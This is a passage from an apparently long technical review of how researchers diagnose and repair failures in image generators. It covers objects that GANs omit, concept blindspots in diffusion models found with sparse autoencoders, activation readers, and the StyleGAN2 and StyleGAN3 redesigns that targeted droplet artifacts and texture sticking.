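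2. Connect these small networks into one network E, which goes from an image all the way back to z, and train it further as a whole.
3. Give E the photograph. It returns a first guess z₀, and the early layers turn z₀ into a first guess r₀ for the activations.
4. Improve the guess by adding a small correction δ_i after each early layer. The search chooses the corrections that minimize

$$\ell(x, G_f(r)) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2, \qquad r = \delta_n + g_n(\cdots(\delta_2 + g_2(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0))))$$

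5. Compare the reconstruction with the photograph, and segment both to see which objects have disappeared.

In step 4, ℓ is the difference in pixels plus the difference in an image classifier's features. The step's second term, with λ set to 1, penalizes large corrections. Without it, the search might return activations unlike any the early layers produce.

The generators skipped people and fences rather than drawing them badly. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence were missing from the reconstructions, and the scene continued as if they had never been there. Given photographs of other kinds of scene, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and the church generator lost some architectural styles even where it kept the large-scale shape of the building.

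Researchers don't yet know why GANs leave out certain objects. Rarity doesn't fully explain it, because the church generator leaves out people but keeps some objects that are less common in its training photographs, such as fountains. One possible reason is that a malformed person makes it easy for the discriminator to identify an image as generated, while an empty path doesn't, so training may favor leaving people out. Bau and colleagues did not test this explanation.

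### What an imperfect search can prove

The argument about the later layers is valid, but it requires that no suitable r exists, and a failed search doesn't prove that. Bau and colleagues checked the search on 100 images that the generator itself had made, so a perfect answer was known to exist for each. The search recovered both the pixels and the activations with an accuracy above 99 percent. They conclude that a large difference between a photograph and its reconstruction is unlikely to be caused by the search.

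This check is easier than the real task because the small backward networks were trained only on activations from this generator, so they give a good starting point for its own images. If the generator never draws large figures, the networks were never trained on one, and their starting point for a photograph of a person is probably much worse. The search then has further to go and can get stuck.

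The penalty on corrections is a further difficulty because it makes the search balance a good reconstruction against small corrections. An r that makes the generator draw the person could exist but be too far from the starting point for the search to choose it. The penalty does make the result more relevant to what the generator normally draws, but the strict argument applies only to a search without it.

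A generator that fails to reproduce one particular person may still be able to draw other people. The charts show that the generators draw fewer people than they should, not that they draw none.

The strongest evidence for the method is that the damage is selective. If the search simply failed on photographs, we would expect it to spoil the church as well as the person standing in front of it. The segmentation counts, which don't rely on any search, also indicate that the same classes are missing. Together, these results make a good case that the generators seldom draw large figures, but the experiment doesn't prove that they cannot. Repeating the search from many starting points, with a weaker penalty, would have made the case stronger.

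Layer inversion searches inside the generator, but it doesn't identify a unit or layer responsible for the missing person, so it doesn't show what to change.

### Conceptual blindspots in text-to-image models

A list of 336 object classes is reasonable for bedrooms and churches but too short for text-to-image models, which are supposed to draw almost anything. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list with a learned dictionary of 32,000 concepts. They studied four diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four were trained at least partly on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web.

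Despite the paper's title, the sparse autoencoder is applied to the outputs of DINOv2, a vision encoder trained to turn images into descriptive features, and not to the generators themselves. Bohacek and colleagues treated each generator as a black box that takes a caption and returns an image. They gave the four generators the captions of 10,000 LAION images, then passed the real and generated images through DINOv2 and then the autoencoder.

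The autoencoder learned its dictionary from the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet. DINOv2 divides each photograph into 261 tokens, and the autoencoder describes each token with at most five dictionary entries. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different dictionaries when training starts from different random numbers. To reduce this variation, the researchers used a variant that builds every entry as a weighted average of real DINOv2 features.

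For each concept k, they compared its average activation ξ_k in the generated images x′ and the real images x:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\!\left(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both collections. The researchers called a concept suppressed if its value was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

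These thresholds are hard to translate into frequencies. By the formula, δ falls below 0.1 only if the average activation drops by more than about 2.2. If a concept appears in one real image in a hundred, with a strength of 10, its average activation is 0.1. A generator that never drew it would then have a δ of σ(−0.1), or about 0.475, which suggests almost perfect agreement. Yet in the published results, many concepts lie near the extremes, and the rare ones tend to show larger discrepancies, so the actual calculation probably rescales the activations in a way the formula omits. An appendix mentions a normalization step but gives few details. The ranking of concepts is easier to use than the cutoffs, though it also depends on the scale of each concept's activations.

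In all four models, suppression was more pronounced than exaggeration. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had very similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82 between their values of δ. The correlations between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two models were much lower, at 0.41 for PixArt and 0.46 for Kandinsky. Many of the gaps are therefore specific to a model and don't simply come from the shared data.

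Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. All four models failed to draw the white space, but only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. Palm trees, wood-textured backgrounds and dark shadows under animals appeared too often. Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one model exaggerated, but found no clear example.

Each concept has to be named by looking at the images that activate it. The researchers tried to automate this with GPT-4o but ended up labeling their examples by hand. When they showed GPT-4o a picture with a heatmap over the wooden background, it described the ring in the foreground. It identified the wood only after they hid the rest of the picture.

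### Testing two of the blindspots

A concept can have a low δ even if the generator is able to draw it, because web captions often fail to describe their images. If a photograph of a garden includes a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention, a generator that works from the caption isn't being asked to draw one. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions cause some of the differences they found.

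For two concepts, they ruled this out by prompting for the object directly. ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts for each concept, and the generators made five images per prompt. The autoencoder ranked the images by how strongly the concept appeared, and people then reviewed all of them. Kandinsky could draw a glossy DVD but generally failed to draw a bird feeder, and the reverse was true of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

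That crossed result is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the prompts were usable and that neither object is impossible for diffusion models in general. But the study covers only two concepts out of thousands and gives no counts of successes and failures.

These failures were also closer to drawing an object badly than to leaving it out, as the GAN did with people. The images sometimes contained part of the object, such as a string or holder for the feeder, or a round hole for the disc. The generators had evidently learned some associations with the words without learning to draw the whole object.

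The study's check on FID is a mathematical bound, not an experiment. It concerns what happens to the Fréchet distance when a matrix D converts a set of features A into a longer list of concepts Z. If σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest factors by which D can stretch a vector, then

$$\sigma_{min}^2\,\mathrm{FID}(A,A') \le \mathrm{FID}(Z,Z') \le \sigma_{max}^2\,\mathrm{FID}(A,A')$$

The proof assumes that D has orthonormal columns. Such a matrix preserves all distances, so it wouldn't change FID. The real autoencoder keeps only the five largest entries for each token, which no fixed matrix can do. The bound therefore doesn't establish that FID is stable under this autoencoder. It also doesn't show whether FID gets worse when a generator can't draw bird feeders, which is the more practical question.

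### Reading the generator's own activations

Segmentation statistics and the DINOv2 dictionary use outside networks to describe finished images, so they work on any generator, including one that is available only through a website. However, they can't show whether a generator lacks an internal representation of bird feeders or has one but fails to draw them, because that requires examining the generator's own activations.

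Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of diffusion models. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) applied them to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only a few denoising steps. Switching on individual features that the autoencoders had learned while the model ran changed its images in recognizable ways. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study how concepts develop during generation.

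In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) connected dictionary entries from different stages of denoising into a graph, with abstract concepts at high noise levels and fine details at low ones. They also warned that interpretations from sparse autoencoders usually lack theoretical guarantees and can reflect the researcher's own expectations. To address this, they proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently sparse description recovers the true concepts behind the data. It is hard to verify whether a real generator meets those conditions.

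These autoencoders are limited as a tool for finding omissions. They learn their dictionary from the generator's activations, so it has no entry for an object the generator never represents. A missing entry is only weak evidence of an omission, since a small dictionary may also lack entries for objects the generator does represent.

They are better suited to attributes that a generator represents but seldom draws. *RAIGen*, published in 2026, describes a method for finding such attributes in Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL. The method selects entries that are rarely active and distinct in meaning from the rest, then identifies each one by the images that activate it most. This could reveal a style or cultural detail that nobody thought to check for, but it would not find an attribute that the generator doesn't represent at all.

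### Asking questions about activations

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't use a dictionary. A language model is trained to answer questions about an image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while the image is still being generated. A small convolutional network compresses the generator's 1,024 image tokens into 64, which go into the language model's input next to the question. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated images.

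Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate versions of the activation reader for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process. They tested them on 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about what the prompt specified and 3,000 about details it left open, such as the color of a door. They compared them with a somewhat larger vision-language model that answered the same questions from a preview of the image decoded at the same step. The activation reader was more accurate at every step, and its lead was clearest at step 6, when the previews are still blurred. Its accuracy was consistently low when it received no activations or activations from the wrong image, so it wasn't just guessing from the wording of the questions.

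Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early. Textures, clothing and colors became much easier to read later, and the number of objects became easier to read mostly in the last interval. This suggests looking at the later steps when a generator draws the wrong number of apples, though the count could be present earlier in a form that the reader can't extract.

The researchers also tested whether the reader had picked out activations that affect the image. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as an oil painting and a watercolor, and used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the generator by their contribution to that difference. They then replaced the outputs of the top components in one picture with those from the other:

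| Components replaced | Chosen with the activation reader | Chosen with the vision-language model | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 38.8% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86.3% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The percentages show how often the picture took on the other attribute. This is good causal evidence, and the random choices are a useful control. But the evidence all comes from one generator, and another language model wrote the questions and judged the answers, with no check against human judgments.

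Using the method to find omissions would be harder. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer could mean either that the information is missing from the activations or that the reader failed to extract it. The reader also had little training on absent objects. Only 0.6 percent of its training questions were about something that wasn't in the image (one of the five questions for 3 percent of the images).

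The training data has another, more important gap. The researchers' questions about the prompt excluded any point on which the image contradicted it. If the prompt was for three apples and the picture showed two, there was no question about the number of apples. This makes sense for teaching the reader correct answers, but it removes many of the cases in which the generator left out something the user asked for. If the prompt was for a bird feeder, the reader might detect traces of the prompt in the activations and report a feeder that isn't in the picture. Comparing its answers for images with and without the requested object would show how often this happens.

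### Attempts at repair

None of these diagnoses has led to a tested fix for an omission. Bau and colleagues left for future work how to get a GAN to draw the missing classes. Bohacek and colleagues suggest giving rare concepts more weight in training or adding examples of them, but they didn't retrain a generator to test either idea.

They compared two existing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of which had received further training on human preferences. The version with further training produced images that were closer to the real ones in their overall mix of concepts. But that training didn't target a particular blindspot, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model had learned to draw DVDs.

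Yamamoto and colleagues used their reader to train small weight adjustments that push a picture toward a chosen attribute. When the rest of the picture could change only modestly, the attribute appeared in 41 percent of images, compared with 17 percent for Concept Sliders, an established method. The targets were styles and conditions such as watercolor, golden-hour light and rain, not things the generator had failed to draw.

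*RAIGen* comes closest to a fix, because it uses the entries it finds to amplify rare attributes during generation. This works on attributes that the generator already represents, but it can't amplify objects that the generator doesn't represent at all. The likely remedy for those is more training data.

Kandinsky's bird feeders would make a good test case. Researchers could first compare the model's activations on prompts with and without a feeder, to see whether there is anything to amplify. They could then try amplification or extra training pictures, rerun the same 50 prompts, and compare the number of feeders before and after. They could also check that other objects hadn't become worse.

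## Blob artifacts in StyleGAN and the redesigned normalization

Nobody has yet tested a repair for the omissions, but StyleGAN's faults led to a complete redesign. In 2019, Karras and colleagues at NVIDIA traced three faults to StyleGAN's design, changed the design to fix each one, and trained new networks. The resulting model, StyleGAN2, had a much better FID than StyleGAN, but almost none of that improvement came from the best-known repair, which removed the droplet artifacts.

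### How StyleGAN uses normalization

A conventional GAN feeds its random numbers z into the first layer. StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced, starts every image from the same learned 4 × 4 grid and brings in the random numbers at every layer. A small network first converts z into a second list of 512 numbers, the code w. From w, each layer computes a style, which consists of a scale and an offset for each feature map. The layer applies them through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

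$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is one feature map, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its values in the current image, and y_s and y_b are the scale and offset. The fraction is instance normalization, which gives every map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however large or small its values were before.

StyleGAN needs this normalization because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and the amplification would otherwise carry over into later layers. Each style affects only one convolution before the next AdaIN resets the scale. Users can therefore mix styles, for example by combining the coarse layers' styles from one face with the fine layers' styles from another, which gives a new face with the pose of the first and the coloring of the second.

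### A droplet in every feature map

Karras and colleagues saw droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN's activations. In nearly every image, the blobs appeared in all feature maps from the 64 × 64 layers upward and grew stronger at each higher resolution. This was puzzling because the discriminator should easily detect such a common artifact, so training should have removed it.

"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" proposes that the droplet compensates for AdaIN removing information about each feature map's overall size. If every value in a map doubles, its standard deviation σ doubles too, and the normalized map stays the same. The map's overall size therefore no longer indicates to later layers whether its feature is strong or faint in this image. The style can set a size, but it depends on w and not on what the convolution has just computed. A tall, narrow spike gets around this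 because it raises σ without changing the map's other values, so the spike's height controls how large those values are after normalization.

Suppose a 64 × 64 map has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one of its 4,096 positions changes to 640. The mean rises only to about 0.16, but the variance rises to about 1 + 640²/4,096 = 101, so the standard deviation is now about 10. Normalization divides the whole map by this number, which shrinks the ordinary values about tenfold and leaves the spike at about 64. A spike of 320 would shrink the ordinary values only about fivefold. The height of one spike can thus control the strength of everything else in the map, though the spike may show up as a spot in the picture.

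When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step from the generator, the droplets disappeared completely, which shows that they depend on normalization. This result is weaker evidence for the spike explanation, because the droplets would also have disappeared if normalization caused them in some other way.

The rare images in which no droplet forms, perhaps one in a thousand, provide more specific evidence. These images are severely corrupted. Karras and colleagues compare one with a normal image. The two look alike at 64 × 64, but at 128 × 128 the normal image has a clear droplet and the corrupted one has none. The corrupted image's facial features are also stronger in the normalized map, as we would expect if no spike is shrinking them. Its values then overshoot at 256 × 256, and several stray droplets appear in later layers.

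This fits the explanation well, but it is one example, and something else may have both prevented the droplet and spoiled the face. A direct test would be to erase the droplet from a normal image's activations and see whether the face breaks in the same way, but Karras and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Weight demodulation

Removing the normalization would have been the simplest fix. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already found that disabling it in StyleGAN unexpectedly raised recall and gave the best FID of the versions they compared. But without it, users could no longer control coarse and fine features separately. Karras and colleagues wanted to cancel the amplification from the style without measuring the feature maps, so that a spike in those maps could not affect the result.

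The derivation has three steps. First, multiplying an input map by its scale s_i has the same effect as multiplying the convolution weights that act on that map:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

The index i stands for the input map, j for the output map, and k for the position within the convolution's small window. Second, assume that the input activations are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation of output map j is

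$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2}$$

Third, divide the weights by this number to bring the output back to a standard deviation of 1:

$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents numerical problems such as division by zero. Karras and colleagues call this last step demodulation.

For example, suppose an output map depends on two input maps through weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and the style's scales are 10 and 1. The scaled weights are 3 and 0.4, and σ is √(9 + 0.16), or about 3.03. Dividing the scaled weights by σ gives 0.991 and 0.132, whose squares add up to 1, so the output has the standard size again. The style still has its intended effect, because the first weight was three-quarters of the second and is now 7.5 times the second.

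The divisor depends only on the weights and the style. A spike of 640 in an input map would pass through the layer as a spike without shrinking the other values, so training no longer favors spikes.

Later networks borrowed the idea, including diffusion models with layers designed to preserve the magnitude of activations. In *LiteVAE*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024) applied it to the decoder that turns a diffusion model's compressed image into pixels. They saw that some areas of the decoder's feature maps had much larger values than the rest, and attributed this to group normalization, which normalizes feature maps several at a time. They replaced it with the demodulation formula, using scales that the network learns once instead of scales computed from a style. The feature maps they show became more even, and the FID of reconstructed images fell from 1.01 to 0.97. That difference is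 too small to be much evidence of better quality, but the work is useful because it shows the same kind of fault and remedy in a network that isn't a StyleGAN.

### When the assumption fails

Demodulation gives the output a standard deviation of 1 only if the inputs also have a standard deviation of 1. If the first input in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the output's would be about 1.99, and the error would carry into the next layer. Instance normalization would have corrected it.

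Song, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Proliferation*, looked at the feature maps of 10,000 StyleGAN2 images and found that the assumption does not hold. In some images, a few feature maps in an early layer have abnormally large values and dominate the next layer's sums. The share of affected maps then grows from layer to layer, and the finished face may have a patch of color on it or background showing through.

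To test the cause, they took an image with the artifact, picked out a suspect feature map in layer 3 by eye, and set it to zero, which removed the artifact. They then inserted the same features into a clean image and got a similar artifact. This is a more direct test than retraining without normalization, because the rest of the network stays the same. But they show results for individual images and give no success rate.

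Song and colleagues saw no significant spreading of this kind in the original StyleGAN, where AdaIN normalizes every feature map. The redesign therefore seems to have replaced an artifact present in nearly every image with one that affects only some.

To reduce the new artifact without retraining, they calculate how many standard deviations, r, a map's average lies from its usual value. If r exceeds 2, they divide the map by 2r, so a map 4 standard deviations away shrinks eightfold. This correction makes generating a face take about five times as long. They compare it with the truncation trick, a common method that avoids bad images by moving each code toward the average code, but also makes the images less varied. The correction had a better FID than truncation, at 11.91 versus 12.56 for faces and 4.47 versus 7.43 for cats. Truncation is easy to beat on this measure because reducing variety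 worsens FID. The comparison also lacks an FID for unmodified StyleGAN2, so it is unclear whether the correction improves FID over the original model.

### The scores

Karras and colleagues introduced their changes one after another and trained a new network each time. They used 70,000 photographs of faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except the last, which is a control:

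| Version | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| Demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| Penalties computed less often | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length penalty | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| No progressive growing, new architectures | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
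| Original StyleGAN with larger networks | 3.98 | 199.2 | 0.716 | 0.422 |

Demodulation removed an artifact that affected nearly every image, but FID changed by only 0.01, which is far below the noise. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed that StyleGAN's FID can vary by up to 14 percent between consecutive training iterations, or about 0.6 here. Karras and colleagues reduce this variation by reporting the snapshot with the lowest FID from each training run, but a difference of 0.01 would still be too small to be meaningful.

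Precision fell by about two percentage points and recall rose by nearly three. Karras and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because truncation can turn recall into precision, but nothing comparable does the reverse. Photographs of cars showed the same pattern, with precision falling from 0.701 to 0.685 and recall rising from 0.435 to 0.488.

The second row also includes smaller changes, such as moving the point at which the network adds random noise. A comparison in the appendix isolates demodulation better, using two large networks that both have spectral normalization, another way of limiting how much a layer can amplify its input. With demodulation, FID was 3.40 and path length was 130.9. Without it, FID was 3.38 and path length was 162.6. In both comparisons, path length was shorter with demodulation and FID was nearly the same.

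Researchers might have traced the blobs to the normalization step without looking at activations, because the blobs were visible and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already improved the scores by disabling the step. Inspection showed that the blobs were present in every image and began at a particular resolution. It also suggested that a replacement had to be unaffected by spikes in the activations.

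### Perceptual path length

Karras, Laine and Aila had introduced perceptual path length, or PPL, to measure how smoothly a picture changes as its code changes. They wanted to detect cases in which a feature that is absent from two faces appears halfway between them. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives the formula as

$$l_{\mathcal{Z}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\; G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

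The calculation takes two random inputs z₁ and z₂, picks a point t on the curved path between them (slerp), and picks a second point ε = 0.0001 further along. It generates an image at each point and measures the difference d between the images. The measure d is usually LPIPS, a weighted difference between the two images' features in a classifier, with weights chosen to match human judgments of similarity. The StyleGAN2 scores use the code w instead of z. A path length of 212.1 means an average LPIPS difference of about 0.0000021 per step.

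Karras and colleagues noticed that path length also correlates with image quality. They calculated it for individual pictures of cats by making small changes to each picture's code. Pictures in the lowest tenth by path length mostly showed well-formed cats, while those in the highest tenth were often badly distorted. They suspect, but did not test, that training stretches the regions of codes that give good images, because the discriminator penalizes broken ones. The broken images would then be squeezed into small regions where the picture changes quickly.

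They also found pairs of generators that the usual scores can barely tell apart. The first generator in each pair is the original StyleGAN, and the second is StyleGAN2 at an early stage of its training:

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, StyleGAN | 8.53 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 924 |
| Cats, early StyleGAN2 | 8.53 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 387 |
| Cars, StyleGAN | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1,485 |
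| Cars, early StyleGAN2 | 3.27 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 437 |

In unselected samples, the early StyleGAN2 more often produces objects shaped like cats or cars. Karras and colleagues attribute the equal FID, precision and recall scores to the underlying classifiers, which rely heavily on texture, whereas people pay more attention to shape. Images with convincing fur but the wrong number of legs may therefore score well.

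The pairs are good evidence that images from models with equal FIDs can differ visibly, although the researchers judged the difference themselves, without independent raters. The pairs are weaker evidence that path length measures quality. StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty that makes its images change more smoothly, so its path length would probably be lower even if its cats were no better.

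Nor can path length serve as a training target by itself, since a generator that always drew the same picture would score a perfect 0. The penalty therefore encourages changes of equal size, not small ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^{T} y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

The matrix J_w describes how each pixel responds to each number in w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the lengths ‖J_wᵀy‖. For faces, the penalty cut path length from 158.0 to 122.5 with little effect on FID. For cars, it cut path length from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. The smoother generator also made it easier to find the code that reproduces a given picture.

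### Progressive growing

The second diagnosis concerned facial features that did not move smoothly with the head. When one of StyleGAN's faces turned to the side, the teeth kept facing the camera. Eyes could stay in one place while the head moved, then jump to another. The researchers blamed progressive growing, a training schedule inherited from Progressive GAN that adds the layers for one resolution at a time, beginning with 8 × 8 pixels. Each resolution is the final output for a while, so its layers learn to draw the finest detail they can. Karras and colleagues think that this detail remains in the middle layers afterward and ties features to particular positions.

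The middle layers of the original StyleGAN showed more fine detail than those of StyleGAN2. But the two networks differ in normalization, size and several other respects as well as in training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect.

Switching off progressive growing was not enough, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that this made StyleGAN's images both worse and less varied. Karras and colleagues therefore looked for an architecture that could train at full resolution from the start. They tested three generators and three discriminators in all nine combinations. The generator they chose produces a small color picture at each resolution, enlarges these pictures and adds them together. The discriminator they chose is a residual network, in which each block adds its result to a copy of its input. These are the results for faces, all without progressive growing:

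| Generator | Original discriminator | Residual discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | FID 4.32, path length 265 | FID 3.58, path length 269 |
| Adds pictures from all resolutions | FID 4.33, path length 169 | FID 3.31, path length 125 |

Removing progressive growing while keeping both original architectures barely changed FID, from 4.34 to 4.32, but more than doubled path length, from 122.5 to 265. Most of the later improvement in FID came from the new discriminator, which is not part of the finished generator.

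The better FID is therefore not evidence that progressive growing caused the misplaced teeth. Testing that would require measuring how details move when the face moves, with and without progressive growing, while keeping everything else the same. Details still stuck to pixel positions in StyleGAN2, and a further redesign, StyleGAN3, dealt with this problem.

### Unused resolution

Because the new generator adds up pictures from different resolutions, Karras and colleagues could also measure how much each resolution contributes. At intervals during training, they generated images from 1,024 random codes, calculated the standard deviation of the pixel values from each resolution, and expressed each as a share of the total.

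At first the low resolutions contributed most, as they do in progressive growing, and the higher ones gradually took over. The 1,024 × 1,024 layers did not dominate by the end, although the researchers had expected them to. The finished pictures looked like sharpened versions of 512 × 512 images and lacked some of the pixel-level detail of the photographs.

Karras and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small. They doubled the number of feature maps in all layers from 64 × 64 upward, which gave the generator 22 percent more weights. The highest resolution then contributed much more, and FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84. Recall rose from 0.449 to 0.492, while precision fell slightly and path length increased.

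Park and Shin (2024), in *Rethinking Image Skip Connections in StyleGAN2*, question whether this generator draws from coarse to fine. The step that turns activations into colors is linear, so enlarging the small pictures and adding them gives the same result as enlarging the activations, joining them into one list per pixel (2,496 entries for a 256 × 256 image) and converting that list to color. The separate pictures therefore may not be meaningful images on their own, and two of them could partly cancel out.

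This complicates the measurement but doesn't invalidate the diagnosis. Only the 1,024 × 1,024 layers can add detail finer than an enlarged 512 × 512 image can show, so a small contribution from them limits sharpness. A large contribution is harder to interpret because it could be smooth color rather than fine detail.

Park and Shin also show that the score can improve without a larger network. They cut the number of feature maps that feed each color picture to an eighth. On faces at 256 × 256, FID fell from 3.71 to 3.37, although the generator had 12 percent fewer weights.

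Larger networks often score better whatever their design, so Karras and colleagues also enlarged the original StyleGAN. Its FID fell from 4.40 to 3.98, an improvement of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the new design. The similar gains suggest that much of the benefit came from size in general and did not depend on the unused resolution they had found. At the larger size, the new design scores 2.84, which is 1.14 better than the old one. At the smaller size, it is 1.09 better. The redesign therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the total improvement of 1.56, and nearly all of that share came with the new generator and discriminator architectures.

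## Details fixed to pixel positions and the redesign that became StyleGAN3

StyleGAN2 removed the droplets but has another fault that doesn't show in single pictures. When a user gradually changes the code w so that a generated animal turns its head, much of the fur stays at the same pixels instead of moving with the head. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this texture sticking. They blame careless signal processing in the generator's layers, and their redesign became StyleGAN3.

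Karras and colleagues had blamed progressive growing for the misplaced teeth. StyleGAN2 doesn't use it, but its details still stick to pixel positions, so progressive growing can't have been the whole cause.

### Two tests for texture sticking

For the first test, the researchers picked a code, generated many images from codes very close to it, and averaged them. The animal's position differs slightly from image to image. If the fur moved with the animal, the average would be evenly blurred. With StyleGAN2, parts of the fur came out sharp, so those hairs must have stayed at the same pixels in most of the images.

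In the second test, the researchers generated a sequence of images by moving gradually from one code to another. They cut the same short vertical strip of pixels from each image and placed the strips side by side in order. Moving hairs should leave wavy lines across the result, but StyleGAN2's hairs mostly left horizontal streaks.

Both tests use only finished images, so they would work on any generator whose input can be varied in small steps, but neither produces a score.

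### Where the position information comes from

A convolution applies the same weights everywhere in a feature map, so in principle it treats all positions alike. A detail can stick to particular pixels only if the layers get information about position. The three sources of this information are image borders, the noise that StyleGAN2 adds to each pixel, and aliasing. Borders provide it because the values that layers fill in beyond the edge differ from real content, and the noise provides it because details based on the noise stay where the noise is.

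A feature map stores values only at grid points, so it can represent only patterns that vary slowly enough. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a grid with s points across the image can hold waves of up to s/2 cycles. When a layer samples faster waves on the grid, they turn into slower ones, which is called aliasing.

With 10 grid points, for example, a 7-cycle wave has the same values at those points as a 3-cycle wave. If the 7-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the 3-cycle wave that replaces it moves to the left. Later layers then receive a pattern that depends on where the object lies relative to the grid.

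ReLU and similar functions create these fast waves. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, which leaves a sharp corner wherever the wave crosses zero, and sharp corners contain arbitrarily fast waves. For example, a 3-cycle wave with a height of 1 becomes the sum of a constant, a 3-cycle wave with a height of 0.5, a 6-cycle wave with a height of 0.21, a 12-cycle wave with a height of 0.04, and so on. The 10-point grid can't hold 6 cycles, so the 6-cycle wave turns into a 4-cycle wave.

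Enlarging a feature map also leaves traces of the grid. Suppose a layer enlarges a 4 × 4 map to 8 × 8 by copying each value into a block of four. Later layers can then distinguish odd columns from even ones. The same thing happens at every resolution, and together the traces are enough to reconstruct a pixel's absolute position. Smoother enlargement leaves fainter traces, but Karras and colleagues found that training amplifies even slight aliasing and combines it across resolutions into textures fixed to pixel positions.

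### Measuring equivariance

The researchers wanted a generator that is equivariant to translation, meaning that shifting its input shifts the picture by the corresponding distance and changes nothing else. Shifting StyleGAN2's 4 × 4 starting grid by a fraction of a cell has no exact meaning, so they replaced the grid with Fourier features, a fixed set of smooth waves that extend in all directions and can be shifted by any distance.

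Let z₀ be this input, g the layers that turn it into a picture, and T_x a shift by x, a distance in pixels of the finished picture. The metric EQ-T compares the picture made from a shifted input with a shifted copy of the original picture:

$$\text{EQ-T} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{I_{max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(g(T_x[z_0]; w) - T_x[g(z_0; w)]\big)^2\right]}$$

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so I_max is 2. The average covers 50,000 random pairs of code and shift, with shifts of up to an eighth of the image's width. It excludes pixels that the shift moves out of view. A second metric, EQ-R, does the same for rotations.

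The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Solving the formula for the typical (root mean square) pixel error e gives

$$e = 2 \cdot 10^{-\text{EQ-T}/20}$$

so an increase of 20 dB means a tenfold smaller error. At 16.23 dB, the error is about 0.31, or 39 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At 63.01 dB, it is about 0.0014, less than a fifth of one step. Karras and colleagues judge from their videos that results above roughly 50 dB look good.

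EQ-T uses whole-pixel shifts. With fractional shifts, the version that reached 63.01 dB on this metric scored only 46.40 dB, and no version exceeded 50 dB. Shifting a finished picture by part of a pixel is itself an approximation, so the reference image is no longer exact.

EQ-T also measures something slightly different from the original problem, which was that fur stays at the same pixel positions when the code changes. EQ-T instead tests what happens when the input shifts and the code stays fixed. The main evidence that the redesign fixed the original problem is a set of side-by-side videos of examples the researchers chose by hand.

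### Removing the position information

Karras and colleagues made their changes one after another and trained a new network for each, using 256 × 256 pixel images of faces that vary in position and tilt. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

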